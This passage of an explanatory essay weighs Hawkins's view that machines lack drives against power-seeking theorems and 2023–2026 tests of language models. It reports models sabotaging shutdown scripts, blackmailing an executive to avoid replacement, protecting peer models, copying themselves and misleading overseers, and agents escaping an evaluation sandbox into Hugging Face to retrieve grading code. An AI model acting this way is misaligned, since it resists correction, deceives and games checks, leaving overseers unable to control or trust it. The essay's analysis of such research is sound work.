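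*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the approach to a range of decision-makers, some of them far from optimal. "Retargetable" means roughly that changing the system's goal changes what it pursues. Suppose the system in the corridor example picks at random between its two favourite end states. Shutdown is one of the two in half of all cases, and the system then picks it half the time, so it shuts down with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It continues with probability 0.75, the same as a system that always picks its favourite.

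The assumption about goals is much harder to drop. Counting arrangements measures how common a kind of goal is among all possible goals, but engineers do not choose goals at random. Suppose training makes nine machines in ten value shutting down on request above everything else, and the goals of the rest are spread evenly over the four end states. Continuing is then best for only 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5 percent of the machines. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but thought it might be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

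In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár took training into account by assuming that a machine learns some goal that fits the rewards it received in training. Many different goals fit those rewards equally well, because the rewards don't cover situations that never came up. Under further simplifying assumptions, they proved that a machine will probably avoid shutting down if it first faces that choice after training. The result is a good reason to include shutdown in training, but it is a weaker argument against owners who have already done so.

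Turner at first defended the study of optimal behaviour against a critic who called it misguided, but he later wrote that the critic had been right. He also came to think it a serious mistake to treat the reward used in training as the trained system's goal. Reward strengthens whatever in the system led to it, and the system may end up pursuing something quite different, or nothing at all. He still found the theorems interesting as results about systems that make plans and rate them by an internal goal. Byrnes's machine with a Judge is such a system, so the theorems fit it better than they fit a machine that mostly imitates people.

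### Gallow and the random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow first asks why an intelligent machine should have desires at all, a question Hawkins could have asked. He calls this a fair concern but sets it aside. He then imagines Sia, a superintelligent and perfectly rational agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks how much follows from these assumptions.

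In this model, if Sia faces a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. She is more likely to prefer continuing in the corridor example only because she would get to choose again afterward. If a lottery picked one of the three end states for her instead, she would be as likely to prefer shutting down as continuing.

Gallow found three ways in which even random desires make some actions more likely than others:

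- **Leaving less to chance.** A gamble averages good and bad outcomes, so it is less likely than a sure thing to be the best option available. (It is also less likely to be the worst.) In the same way, one die shows a six more often than two dice average six.
- **Keeping more choices for later.** Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and so on for many days. She will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be her favourite.
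- **Keeping her desires.** If she keeps them, she can later choose between two prizes according to what she wants now. If she changes them, she will end up with one particular prize. There are three possible results, each equally likely to be her favourite, and two of them require her to keep her desires. In this simple case she therefore keeps them two times out of three.

He did not find a general tendency to survive, gather resources or become more intelligent. His best example is a game of Russian roulette. In each round Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds she has eleven plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, the chance that she plays at least one round is ten in eleven. A tendency to keep choices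 open can therefore make an agent more likely to risk its life.

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false. His argument is effective against the claim that rationality alone makes a machine dangerous. It supports Hawkins less, because random desires are very unlike the goals people give machines. Sia may happen to prefer a world in which she dies in the third round, but people who build a robot to construct a habitat on Mars give it a goal that requires it to keep working.

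Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue a goal it has. This seems right about what rationality requires. But an engineer may well build a machine that compares possible futures by its present goal, and such a machine will usually rate a future in which it has dropped that goal as worse, even if rationality does not require it to keep the goal.

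In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises the more abstract difficulty that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If a machine ranks plans by their probability of success, its builders have already supplied that account.

### Thorstad's Dreamland

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), both by David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticise the theorems. He thinks that people who fear a takeover conflate claims of very different strength. Power may be useful for most goals even if most agents do not pursue it, and agents may pursue it without wanting enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month but does not want to rule the world.

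Machines could have reason to avoid being switched off without having any reason to take over. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and only conjectured that machines would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. This supports Hawkins's claim that machines will not threaten human existence of their own accord. It doesn't support his assumption that machines will keep accepting instructions, because a robot that blocks one shutdown order has stopped accepting them, even if it wants nothing else from anyone.

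Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of many states in which the machine does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The machine can move between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland has a hundred states and the rest of the world still has three end states, the most valued state is in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 103. By the reasoning in the corridor example, going to Dreamland is best for 97 percent of goals.

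If counting states is a sound way to predict what machines will want, engineers can make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it isn't, we can infer little about what machines will want from the number of states. The counting would presumably fail because a sensible machine would treat counting one flock of sheep as much the same as counting another. Thorstad is more sympathetic to this second answer, but he points out that it also undermines the original argument, which relied on shutdown being only one state among many.

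This is a serious problem for the theorems as predictions. Anyone who uses them has to say which differences between outcomes are likely to matter to a machine's goals, and the mathematics does not supply that. But Russell's argument about the coffee robot does not depend on counting outcomes. A robot whose goal is to deliver coffee cannot do so once it is shut down, however many ways there are of shutting it down.

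Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent by rearranging its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. On paper, one can swap the values he assigns to these outcomes, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have grown up preferring robbery. Listing many other crimes he might commit against her adds many more arrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, he thinks a superintelligent machine would need far less than perfect training to see that letting itself be shut down is better than disempowering humanity.

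Thorstad supports this with an example from Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everybody tumours to test drugs on them. He asked GPT-4o, a language model that he considered far from the best available, whether it would do this. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. He also discusses a simple program that learned to open chests with keys, but kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when it was in a place full of keys. He argues that a model trained on text about nearly every subject is much less likely to make that mistake.

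Hawkins compares a world model to a map. If a world model contains no motives, then adding an excellent account of human morality doesn't give it any. Such a model may include the fact that giving people tumours is wrong, just as a general's map shows where the hospital is. GPT-4o's answer shows that it had this knowledge and that its training led it to give the decent answer when somebody asked, but not whether the same knowledge would govern its actions in a long task. Thorstad's reply to the theorems therefore depends on training that gives machines good motives as well as good information, and by Hawkins's own account the neocortex alone does not supply motives.

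### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answered earlier work by Gallow and Thorstad. He thought power is useful for most goals in some situations, and tried to specify which ones. His agents, like Gallow's, choose the option with the highest expected value by their own goals, which nobody else knows.

In Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can bring about everything it could from the other position, plus something else. An agent with unknown goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a surviving agent can either do nothing, which has roughly the same results as being dead, or do something else. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised, since an idle robot still uses electricity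 and people may react to it differently than to a broken one.

Gallow had objected that results like this are too easy. Power is useful if an agent gives up nothing to get it, but the same is true of birthday candles, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect those. Tarsney replied that an agent may also be willing to give something up for power or take risks to get it. Suppose a machine expects a result worth 0.6 with its present computers and 0.7 with better ones, but trying to get the better ones might ruin the project and leave a result worth 0. Trying improves its expected result as long as the chance of ruin is below one in seven.

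Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney found a firm limit that applies to such choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and a machine has to choose between two kinds of power. It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each, or it can favour one outcome, giving it a chance of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

- A machine that is happy with every outcome except one (worth 1, 1, 1 and 0) does better to rule out the bad one. It can then expect 1, compared with 5/6 if it favours a good one.
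- A machine that wants only one outcome (worth 1, 0, 0 and 0) does better to favour it. It can then expect 1/2, compared with 1/3 if it rules one of the others out.

Nobody can say which option gives a machine more power, in a sense that predicts what it will do, without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proved that every complete ranking of situations by power has this problem.

He made an exception for machines with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with almost any goal, so the details of the goal matter much less. But he thinks the theorems may predict relatively little if machines operate in a world like the present one, where pursuing power is risky and even the most powerful people are far from all-powerful.

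This fits well with Hawkins's view that a machine could not take over unless it commanded most of the world's resources. If Hawkins is right that no machine will come close to that, Tarsney's strongest result never applies. If he is wrong, a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to take the opportunity, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to give up too much to try. Hawkins therefore needs his claim about what machines will be able to do, which his claim about where human ambition comes from cannot replace.

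A machine can gain power without people losing any. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so polite that each would get any toppings he asked for, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can get the outcome it wants only if the others cannot prevent it.

### An incentive without a prediction

*The Veto Variable*, a preprint of September 2026, tries to avoid the problem of random goals. It treats people's ability to override a machine as a disadvantage to the machine whatever its goal, and so derives the direction of the incentive without assuming any distribution of goals. The part of Gallow's critique that depends on how desires are distributed therefore does not apply to it. But the paper concedes that knowing the incentive's direction without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

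Russell's coffee robot has an incentive to disable its off switch whenever a shutdown is possible, but it leaves the switch alone if the chance of shutdown is too small to make disabling it worthwhile.

### A machine with no favourite ending

The theorems do not address Hawkins's claim that a world model is like a map. If all four end states have the same value, all 24 arrangements are identical, and the system has no reason to prefer the corridor to shutdown. Tarsney assigns such goals a probability of zero because he does not consider a system that values every outcome equally to be a real agent. Gallow assumes from the start that Sia has desires. None of these results covers the machine that Hawkins described in 2004, so they cannot show that it would want anything.

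By 2021, however, Hawkins wanted his machines to have goals, and he asked why anyone would design one that stopped accepting new instructions. In the corridor example, nobody has to design it that way, because three of the four possible favourites already give the system a reason to avoid shutdown. The builders have to take a specific step to make it accept shutdown, such as giving shutdown on request the highest value. They may be able to do this reliably, and no theorem shows that they can't. How often they succeed depends on what goals, if any, machines acquire in training, and Gallow thought that finding out would take careful experiments.

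## 2023 to 2026: what tests of language models show about survival and copying

Language models let researchers run the kind of experiment Gallow had asked for. The models can follow instructions, operate a computer and write out their reasoning, so a tester can arrange for a shutdown to interrupt a model's task and watch what it does. But Hawkins does not think language models are intelligent, so it isn't obvious how relevant these tests are to his argument.

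### What Hawkins makes of chatbots

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Chinese outlet Jiemian News asked Hawkins whether it was really AI, and he said no. "Chatbots only know the statistics of text," he told Sima in *‘AI will not destroy humanity’*. He said people learn by moving about, touching things and seeing what happens, whereas a chatbot can only play back text based on what people have written. He attributed the recent progress to larger training datasets, not new algorithms, and expected people to become as used to chatbots as they are to calculators. He named misinformation and warfare as the obvious dangers of AI and saw no direct threat to human survival.

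Hawkins still held this view in 2025. On Life With Machines, he described deep learning as fancy pattern matching and predicted that an AI that works more like a brain would eventually surpass human intelligence. In February of that year, on episode 281 of The Jim Rutt Show, he repeated that a neocortex, like a map, has no goals of its own, but that someone can give it a goal and it will work out how to get there. He thought people should be careful about giving it goals, but he saw no risk in the modelling system itself and dismissed the idea that it might run out of control.

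Hawkins's own kind of machine is not ready for such tests, because it has no long task for a shutdown to interrupt. Viviane Clay, who directs the Thousand Brains Project, told The Jim Rutt Show that the project's software, Monty, can learn an object from fourteen camera views and then recognise it from new angles. It could not yet manipulate anything. In the project's *2026 and Beyond* (December 2025), Hawkins presented plans to expand its community, build a platform and add capabilities over the next year.

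Clay takes seriously the risks that the technology will be misused or controlled by a few people. In the Thousand Brains Project's *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, she explains that the project gives its code away partly because no powerful technology will stay in the hands of one well-meaning owner. She adds that people can easily see how Monty reaches its conclusions, which makes it easier to build safeguards around it. This is an advantage over a language model. But anyone who downloads the code can also give it a goal, so other people, as well as Hawkins and Clay, will need to be careful about goals.

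Hawkins claims that a machine will not care about its own survival unless somebody makes it care. That claim is general enough to cover language models, even if he is right about chatbots and a test of one is not a test of the machine he has in mind. Language models began as predictors of text, without hunger or an amygdala, and nobody deliberately added a will to survive. By his reasoning, they should not care about being switched off, just like the conscious machine he said he would happily unplug.

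Language models complicate Hawkins's argument. After a model has learned to predict text, its makers train it further, often with a reward signal, to follow instructions and complete tasks. This further training gives the model something like a goal. The text it learns from also comes from people, who have old brains and write a great deal about their fears and ambitions.

### The shutdown script

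Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, published its first shutdown results in May 2025. It gave each model simple maths problems, which the model had to request one at a time. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would run a script to shut the machine down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the script and went on to answer more problems.

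TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the script in 12 runs out of 100, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, even though the instructions politely asked them to allow the shutdown. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI never did. With only 100 runs each, o4-mini's single case does not show that it differs from the models that scored zero. A model that sabotaged the script 3 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of never doing so in 100 runs.

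Palisade then removed the sentence asking the models to allow the shutdown, and o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs. This widely quoted figure comes from runs in which o3 had a task to finish and no instruction to allow the shutdown. The 7 runs in which o3 resisted despite being asked to allow the shutdown are harder to explain.

Later in 2025 Palisade tried stronger wording. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes instructions in capital letters that the model must allow itself to be shut down even if its task is unfinished. One version added that this took priority over any other instruction. Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47 percent of one set of tests.

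Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade expanded the experiment to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, published in 2026. Thorstad (2026) examines the results in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time without an instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction reduced resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the wording made clear that the shutdown mattered more than the task. Its resistance fell to 2 percent only when the instruction took priority over everything else.

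Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports a rise from 93 to 97 percent for Grok 4 under the stricter wording. The difference may come from where the testers put the instruction. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message. Palisade also tried the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user writes to it, and was surprised to find models consistently less likely to obey an instruction there. That would worry a company, which would normally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

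### What happened when the instructions were clear

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, ran the same test to find out why models resist shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they examined the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked. The model appeared to be misguidedly trying to finish what it treated as its main task. When they stated in the instructions that complying with a shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting.

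The testers also told the models how to comply, which was to keep requesting problems. According to Thorstad, this completely removed the resistance in three leading models. So did giving a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that the testers were going to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one, which would presumably make an animal with a drive to survive resist more.

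Palisade's researchers had not claimed to have found a survival drive, and their paper's title attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks. But in other runs, they found that some models resisted more after being told they would never run again. The two results are not fully consistent, but the instructions differed, and a clear order to comply may affect a model's behavior more than any information about its future.

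Some of the models were probably just confused, since the original set-up gave them conflicting instructions, but confusion doesn't seem to explain all of the resistance. A request to allow a shutdown is not very hard to understand. A cleaner told to finish the floor and to leave if the guard asks might misread the priorities and keep mopping, but locking the guard out would show that he knew the guard was about to stop the work. Confusion should also be most common in the weakest models, whereas the three that resisted most were the most capable of the thirteen.

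The clearer wording changed the task. The coffee robot that scores a point for following its latest instruction has no reason to disable its off switch, and a model that has learned to put compliance first is in much the same position. Thorstad makes a related point about his dog, which picks things up on walks and drops them when he asks. The dog would rather eat what it finds, but it prefers to obey once he tells it to drop something. A model could likewise prefer finishing its task to stopping, yet prefer to stop once someone has asked.

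These results fit Hawkins's view of drives fairly well, because they can be explained without supposing that o3 was afraid of anything. They fit his other assumption less well. In *A Thousand Brains* he asked why anyone would design a machine that ignored new instructions, but several of these models sometimes ignored them even though their designers wanted them to comply.

Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless people intervene. He denies this is good evidence that a machine would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Nothing in the Palisade test did significant harm. The test was one study of one task, most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and further clarification removed the remaining resistance in the models that DeepMind tried.

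These are good reasons not to extrapolate from maths problems to the end of humanity. The point about Grok 4 is weaker than it looks, since o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in about nine runs out of ten unless told to comply. A company has to remember to give that instruction and put it in the right place. Small rates also matter when there are many machines. If a company runs 1,200 agents and each resists 2 percent of the time, it should expect about 24 of them to resist a general shutdown.

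### Blackmail at an invented company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested sixteen models from several companies in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, June 2025). Each model handled email for a fictional firm. In the best-known version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon because the firm was changing direction, and that the same executive was having an affair. Nobody told the model to act on either fact.

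Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the scenario, so the researchers adapted the scenario for it, and o3 then used blackmail in 9 percent of runs. When the instructions prohibited using personal information as leverage, among other things, Claude Opus 4's rate fell to 37 percent.

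The study's most useful tests for Hawkins's argument separated a threat to the model from a threat to its goal. When the firm had no plan to replace the model and no disagreement with its goal, the models did not blackmail anybody. When the firm changed direction but left the model in place, some leaked confidential documents to a competitor that shared their goal, which fits instrumental reasoning. But many models also resorted to blackmail when the only threat was replacement. On Omohundro's argument, a machine with only that goal should have no reason to resist a successor that will pursue it equally well.

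This looks more like self-preservation than anything in the Palisade test, but a model might also act this way because it doubts that its successor would do the job properly, or because it is acting out a story. The researchers had put little in the inbox except a deadline, a secret and a villain, and had left the model few other ways to influence events. Language models are trained on many thrillers, where what follows from such a setup is easy to guess.

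One result counts against the idea that the models were only finishing a story. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs where it wrote that the deployment was real, and in 6.5 percent where it wrote that it was being tested. If it had treated the scenario as fiction, one would expect the opposite. But what a model writes about its situation isn't a reliable guide to how it treats the situation, and the runs may have differed in other ways.

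Anthropic said that it knew of no case of such behaviour in real use. A later finding by Google DeepMind researchers, reported by Fortune (2026), may help to explain why. The risk of a model scheming or sabotaging things to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing when its instructions did not stress the importance of its goal, and the researchers said that companies almost never stress this in their instructions to models. This is reassuring about ordinary office work in early 2026, but less so about the machines that Hawkins hopes to send to Mars, because their owners would have good reason to stress that the habitat must be finished.

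### A machine that protects another machine

In April 2026 researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses reported that models will also act to keep other models running, which they called peer preservation. In one case Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a friendly history with. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the study, told Fortune that her team's instructions did not emphasise the importance of the task or goal.

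A machine whose only goal is to finish its own work has no obvious reason to do this. It might have one if it needed the other model's help, but past friendliness does not mean it needs that help. The researchers suggested that the models may be reproducing patterns in human writing, in which people protect relatives, friends and even strangers. According to a second Fortune article (2026), they also mentioned a general aversion to harming other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The aversion would not be surprising, since companies train their models to be considerate.

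Hawkins worries about people adding the unpleasant parts of the old brain to machines. This behaviour resembles the pleasant parts but still interferes with an off switch.

### How human writing could supply a drive

Hawkins separates knowing from wanting, which seems to rule out imitation as a source of drives. If a machine's world model is like a map, it can include the fact that people dread death, and plead, lie and bargain to avoid it, without giving the machine any reason to do the same.

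This holds as long as something else reads the map and decides what to do. In a language model, the same process predicts and acts. The model learned to produce text by predicting what comes next, and it acts by producing text, including the commands that operate a computer. Suppose the text so far describes an assistant whose employer is about to destroy it. A good predictor has learned that characters in this position often resist. If the system's next action is a likely continuation of that text, the system will often resist too, even without a separate drive to survive.

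Hawkins's 2004 theory contains a similar idea, that predicting an arm movement causes it. In that theory, though, the old brain's drives still determined which predictions an animal would act on. In a language model, the situation described in the text and the model's later training determine which predictions the model acts on, and neither has to come from an artificial amygdala.

So a machine with nothing like an old brain can still show traces of one, because people wrote its training data. Hawkins could reply that this is one more reason to build machines that learn by touching objects such as cups instead of by reading. That would be a fair reply for Monty as it is now. But a machine with general intelligence would presumably have to learn to read, and its safety would then depend on whether it uses what it reads about people only as information.

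A model that resists shutdown because the scene resembles a thriller should stop when the scene changes, and its makers can train it on different examples. A machine with a lasting goal would keep looking for ways to avoid shutdown in any scene, so imitation is the weaker threat in this respect. But while it lasts, imitation can do the same damage, since a blackmail letter can harm the executive who receives it whether or not the model was playing a part.

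### Which explanation fits which test

Confusion over instructions, instrumental reasoning and imitation should each produce different results, and different tests support different explanations. Confusion should disappear when instructions are clearly worded and become rarer as models improve. It explains part of the Palisade results but very little of the blackmail, because a threat to expose an affair is hard to attribute to misunderstood instructions.

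If a model's resistance to shutdown is instrumental, meaning that it resists only to finish its task, it should resist when a shutdown would leave the task unfinished and stop resisting when compliance is part of the task. Palisade and DeepMind found roughly this. This motive also explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning was about completing the problems. In these cases, the model had a job lasting a few minutes and treated the script as an obstacle to it. These results don't show that training has given models a general policy of staying alive whatever they are doing.

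Imitation best explains the cases in which no task was at stake, such as blackmail by a model whose successor would share its goal, or a model's protection of a friendly peer. The evidence for imitation is mostly indirect, because the researchers inferred it from the models' behaviour and did not compare them with otherwise identical models trained without text about people trying to survive. That experiment would be expensive, but more informative than testing many more scenarios.

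More than one of these explanations can apply to the same run. A model might infer that a shutdown would stop its work, then choose blackmail from the available responses because that is what people in stories do. None of the explanations requires anyone to have built in a drive, and all of them are compatible with Hawkins's view that intelligence alone does not produce a desire to live. However, the systems people build always include something besides intelligence, which is a problem for his argument.

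### Copying on request

Hawkins did not expect machines to be able to replicate unless people went to great lengths. In December 2024, Pan and three colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* that language models already could. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two models whose files anyone can download, the tools to operate a computer and told each to make a working copy of itself. Llama succeeded in 50 percent of trials and Qwen in 90 percent.

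The result is correct within its limits, and nobody at the companies involved had set out to build a replicator. But the researchers had removed most of the obstacles. The models could reach their own files, they had a suitable computer to run on, and no one was trying to stop them. In a larger study the next year, Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

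The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied how a model would manage in less helpful conditions. In *RepliBench* (April 2025), Black and colleagues divided replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's files, installing them on another computer, and keeping the copy running for a long time. They built 86 tasks covering these parts, grouped into 20 families, and tested five leading models on them.

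The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of them on the hardest versions. Models could rent computers from a cloud provider and copy files out past simple security, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers require and to set up a copy that would survive for long. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but were improving quickly.

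Succeeding once in ten attempts is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds on only about 7 percent of attempts has a better than even chance of meeting it. Replication also requires all the parts to work together. If a model has a 0.5 chance of completing each of the four parts, and any failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing all four is 0.5⁴, or one in sixteen. If it can try each part twice, the chance rises to nearly one in three. Testing the parts separately can therefore make a model look closer to replicating than it is, but the gap shrinks quickly if the model can fail unnoticed and try again.

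In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that success rates in its replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. It thought an attempt outside the laboratory was still unlikely to succeed. Still, the ability grew without anybody going to great lengths to provide it, as models got better at programming and administration, skills that companies were eager to sell.

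### Copying that nobody asked for

Nearly all of these figures describe models that were following instructions. A model that copies itself when told to shows that it is able to, which does not contradict Hawkins's claim that machines will not want to replicate. The institute reported at the end of 2025 that it had seen no model attempt replication spontaneously.

A few cases fall in between. Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, described one in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). They gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus a goal, told it to pursue that goal above all else, and let it find a note about plans to replace it with a model that had a different goal. In some runs it copied files that it wrongly took to be its own over those of its replacement, then gave its supposed employers misleading answers about what had happened.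 Pan and colleagues also reported cases in which a system copied itself without being explicitly told to.

The Claude case resembles the weather machine that made one backup. Claude had a task, and one copy was enough to help with it. Its instructions also stressed its goal, using the kind of language that DeepMind later found made the difference. Nobody has reported a language model multiplying for its own sake, as a virus does, and there is no particular reason to expect it while people decide which models to keep. The evidence up to 2026 supports Hawkins on this point.

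### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another and from the outside world. They did considerable damage, but they were not trying to survive or reproduce.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, which METR thought explained their conduct better than a wish to steal the answers.

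According to OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on what others had done and went further on 19 July. They ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private code used for grading. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

None of this required an old brain. An agent rewarded in training for high scores can use knowledge about scoring in almost any test, much as Omohundro's chess robot can use money. METR inferred the motive from what the agents did and wrote, so it could be partly wrong. But curiosity about the grading is a much simpler explanation than a wish for freedom. Byrnes had warned of a similar problem, in which a machine pursues the measure instead of what its makers wanted to measure.

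The incident also bears on whether models could replicate in practice. In 2025 RepliBench tested whether a model could get past simple security set up for the purpose. A year later, agents got out of an environment that a leading company believed was closed and into another organisation's computers. Getting into a computer is one step in replication, which also requires installing a large model there and keeping it running. These agents managed that step without any instruction to leave their environment. They also worked together, which tests of a single model do not measure.

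Hawkins can argue that these were pattern matchers, not intelligent machines, and that the people who applied them were at fault. California also blamed people when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. But in 2025 Hawkins told his interviewer that fears of machines getting out of control were nonsense, and he was talking about machines he expects to be far more capable than a chatbot. In July 2026 about 700 agents got out of their owner's control for a time, for a petty reason, and Hawkins's argument from machines' lack of drives would have given the owner no reason to expect it.

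## 2012 to 2026: attempts to design intelligence without goals

The machine Hawkins described in 2004 had only senses and a memory that learned to predict. It therefore had no goals, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were pursuing high scores. Others have since tried to work out whether engineers can build a capable machine without goals, and whether people would be content to use one.

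### Google Maps as a model for AI

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the institute that Muehlhauser directed in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. He complained that people who worried about AI neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. It shows a route, and the user decides whether to drive it. Muehlhauser read a draft and thought the point was mistaken, but he conceded that the institute had not answered it clearly in writing.

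Google Maps does more than Hawkins's map, because it plans routes as well as describing the roads. It is safe mainly because a person has to approve the route before anyone drives it.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied to this kind of proposal in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that systems that only compute and leave every action to people will be less valuable and less intelligent than systems that act for themselves.

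The first claim is partly about time. A machine that needs two seconds for each step of a 500-step job finishes in about seventeen minutes on its own. If a person spends thirty seconds approving each step, the job takes nearly four and a half hours, and that person can do little else in the meantime.

The second claim is that learning itself involves choosing what to do. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature at which a glue fails, to the nearest degree, within a 1,000-degree range. A system that picks its own tests can halve the range each time, so it needs only ten. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs about 700 to have an even chance of testing the two temperatures on either side of the failure point.

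Gwern wrote that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". That now looks too strong, because language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a huge body of text that they did not choose. But developers then trained many of them with rewards. The engineer in the glue example would also still much prefer the system that chooses its own tests.

### A scientist that only reports probabilities

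In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a more ambitious kind of tool, which they called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, had sided with Russell against him in the 2019 debate.

Bengio and his colleagues think an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A program that labels photographs as accurately as its data allow has no preference, but it acquires one if somebody makes it give cats double weight. Scientist AI is meant to have plenty of intelligence but no goals, and it can only report probabilities.

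LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build AI without goals of its own, holds that understanding can be separated from preferences about how the world turns out. Hawkins holds much the same view, but the two men differ about how easy the separation is. Hawkins expects a machine to lack goals unless somebody adds them, while Bengio expects the usual ways of training AI to produce goals that nobody specified, and wants a design that prevents this.

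In this design, a world model generates theories, written as statements about causes and effects, that explain the data. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. A theory gets more weight the better it fits the data, and every extra bit of length halves its weight.

For example, suppose two theories explain a drug trial equally well, but the first is one bit shorter, so it gets a weight of 2/3 and the second gets 1/3. The chance of serious side effects is 0.03 under the first theory and 0.9 under the second. A system that used only the best theory would report 0.03. Scientist AI should report 2/3 × 0.03 + 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.32, which would make a doctor much more careful.

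Once someone has fixed the data and the way of weighting theories, each consistent question has one correct answer. This matters for safety because a system that always gives that answer cannot choose a different one based on how it would affect people.

A language model that has read many human pleas for life may produce one of its own. The Scientist AI design also addresses this problem, by requiring the system to treat "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as separate statements. The system then treats a plea for life as evidence about the person who wrote it, explains it by that person's fear, and is not rewarded for writing a similar one.

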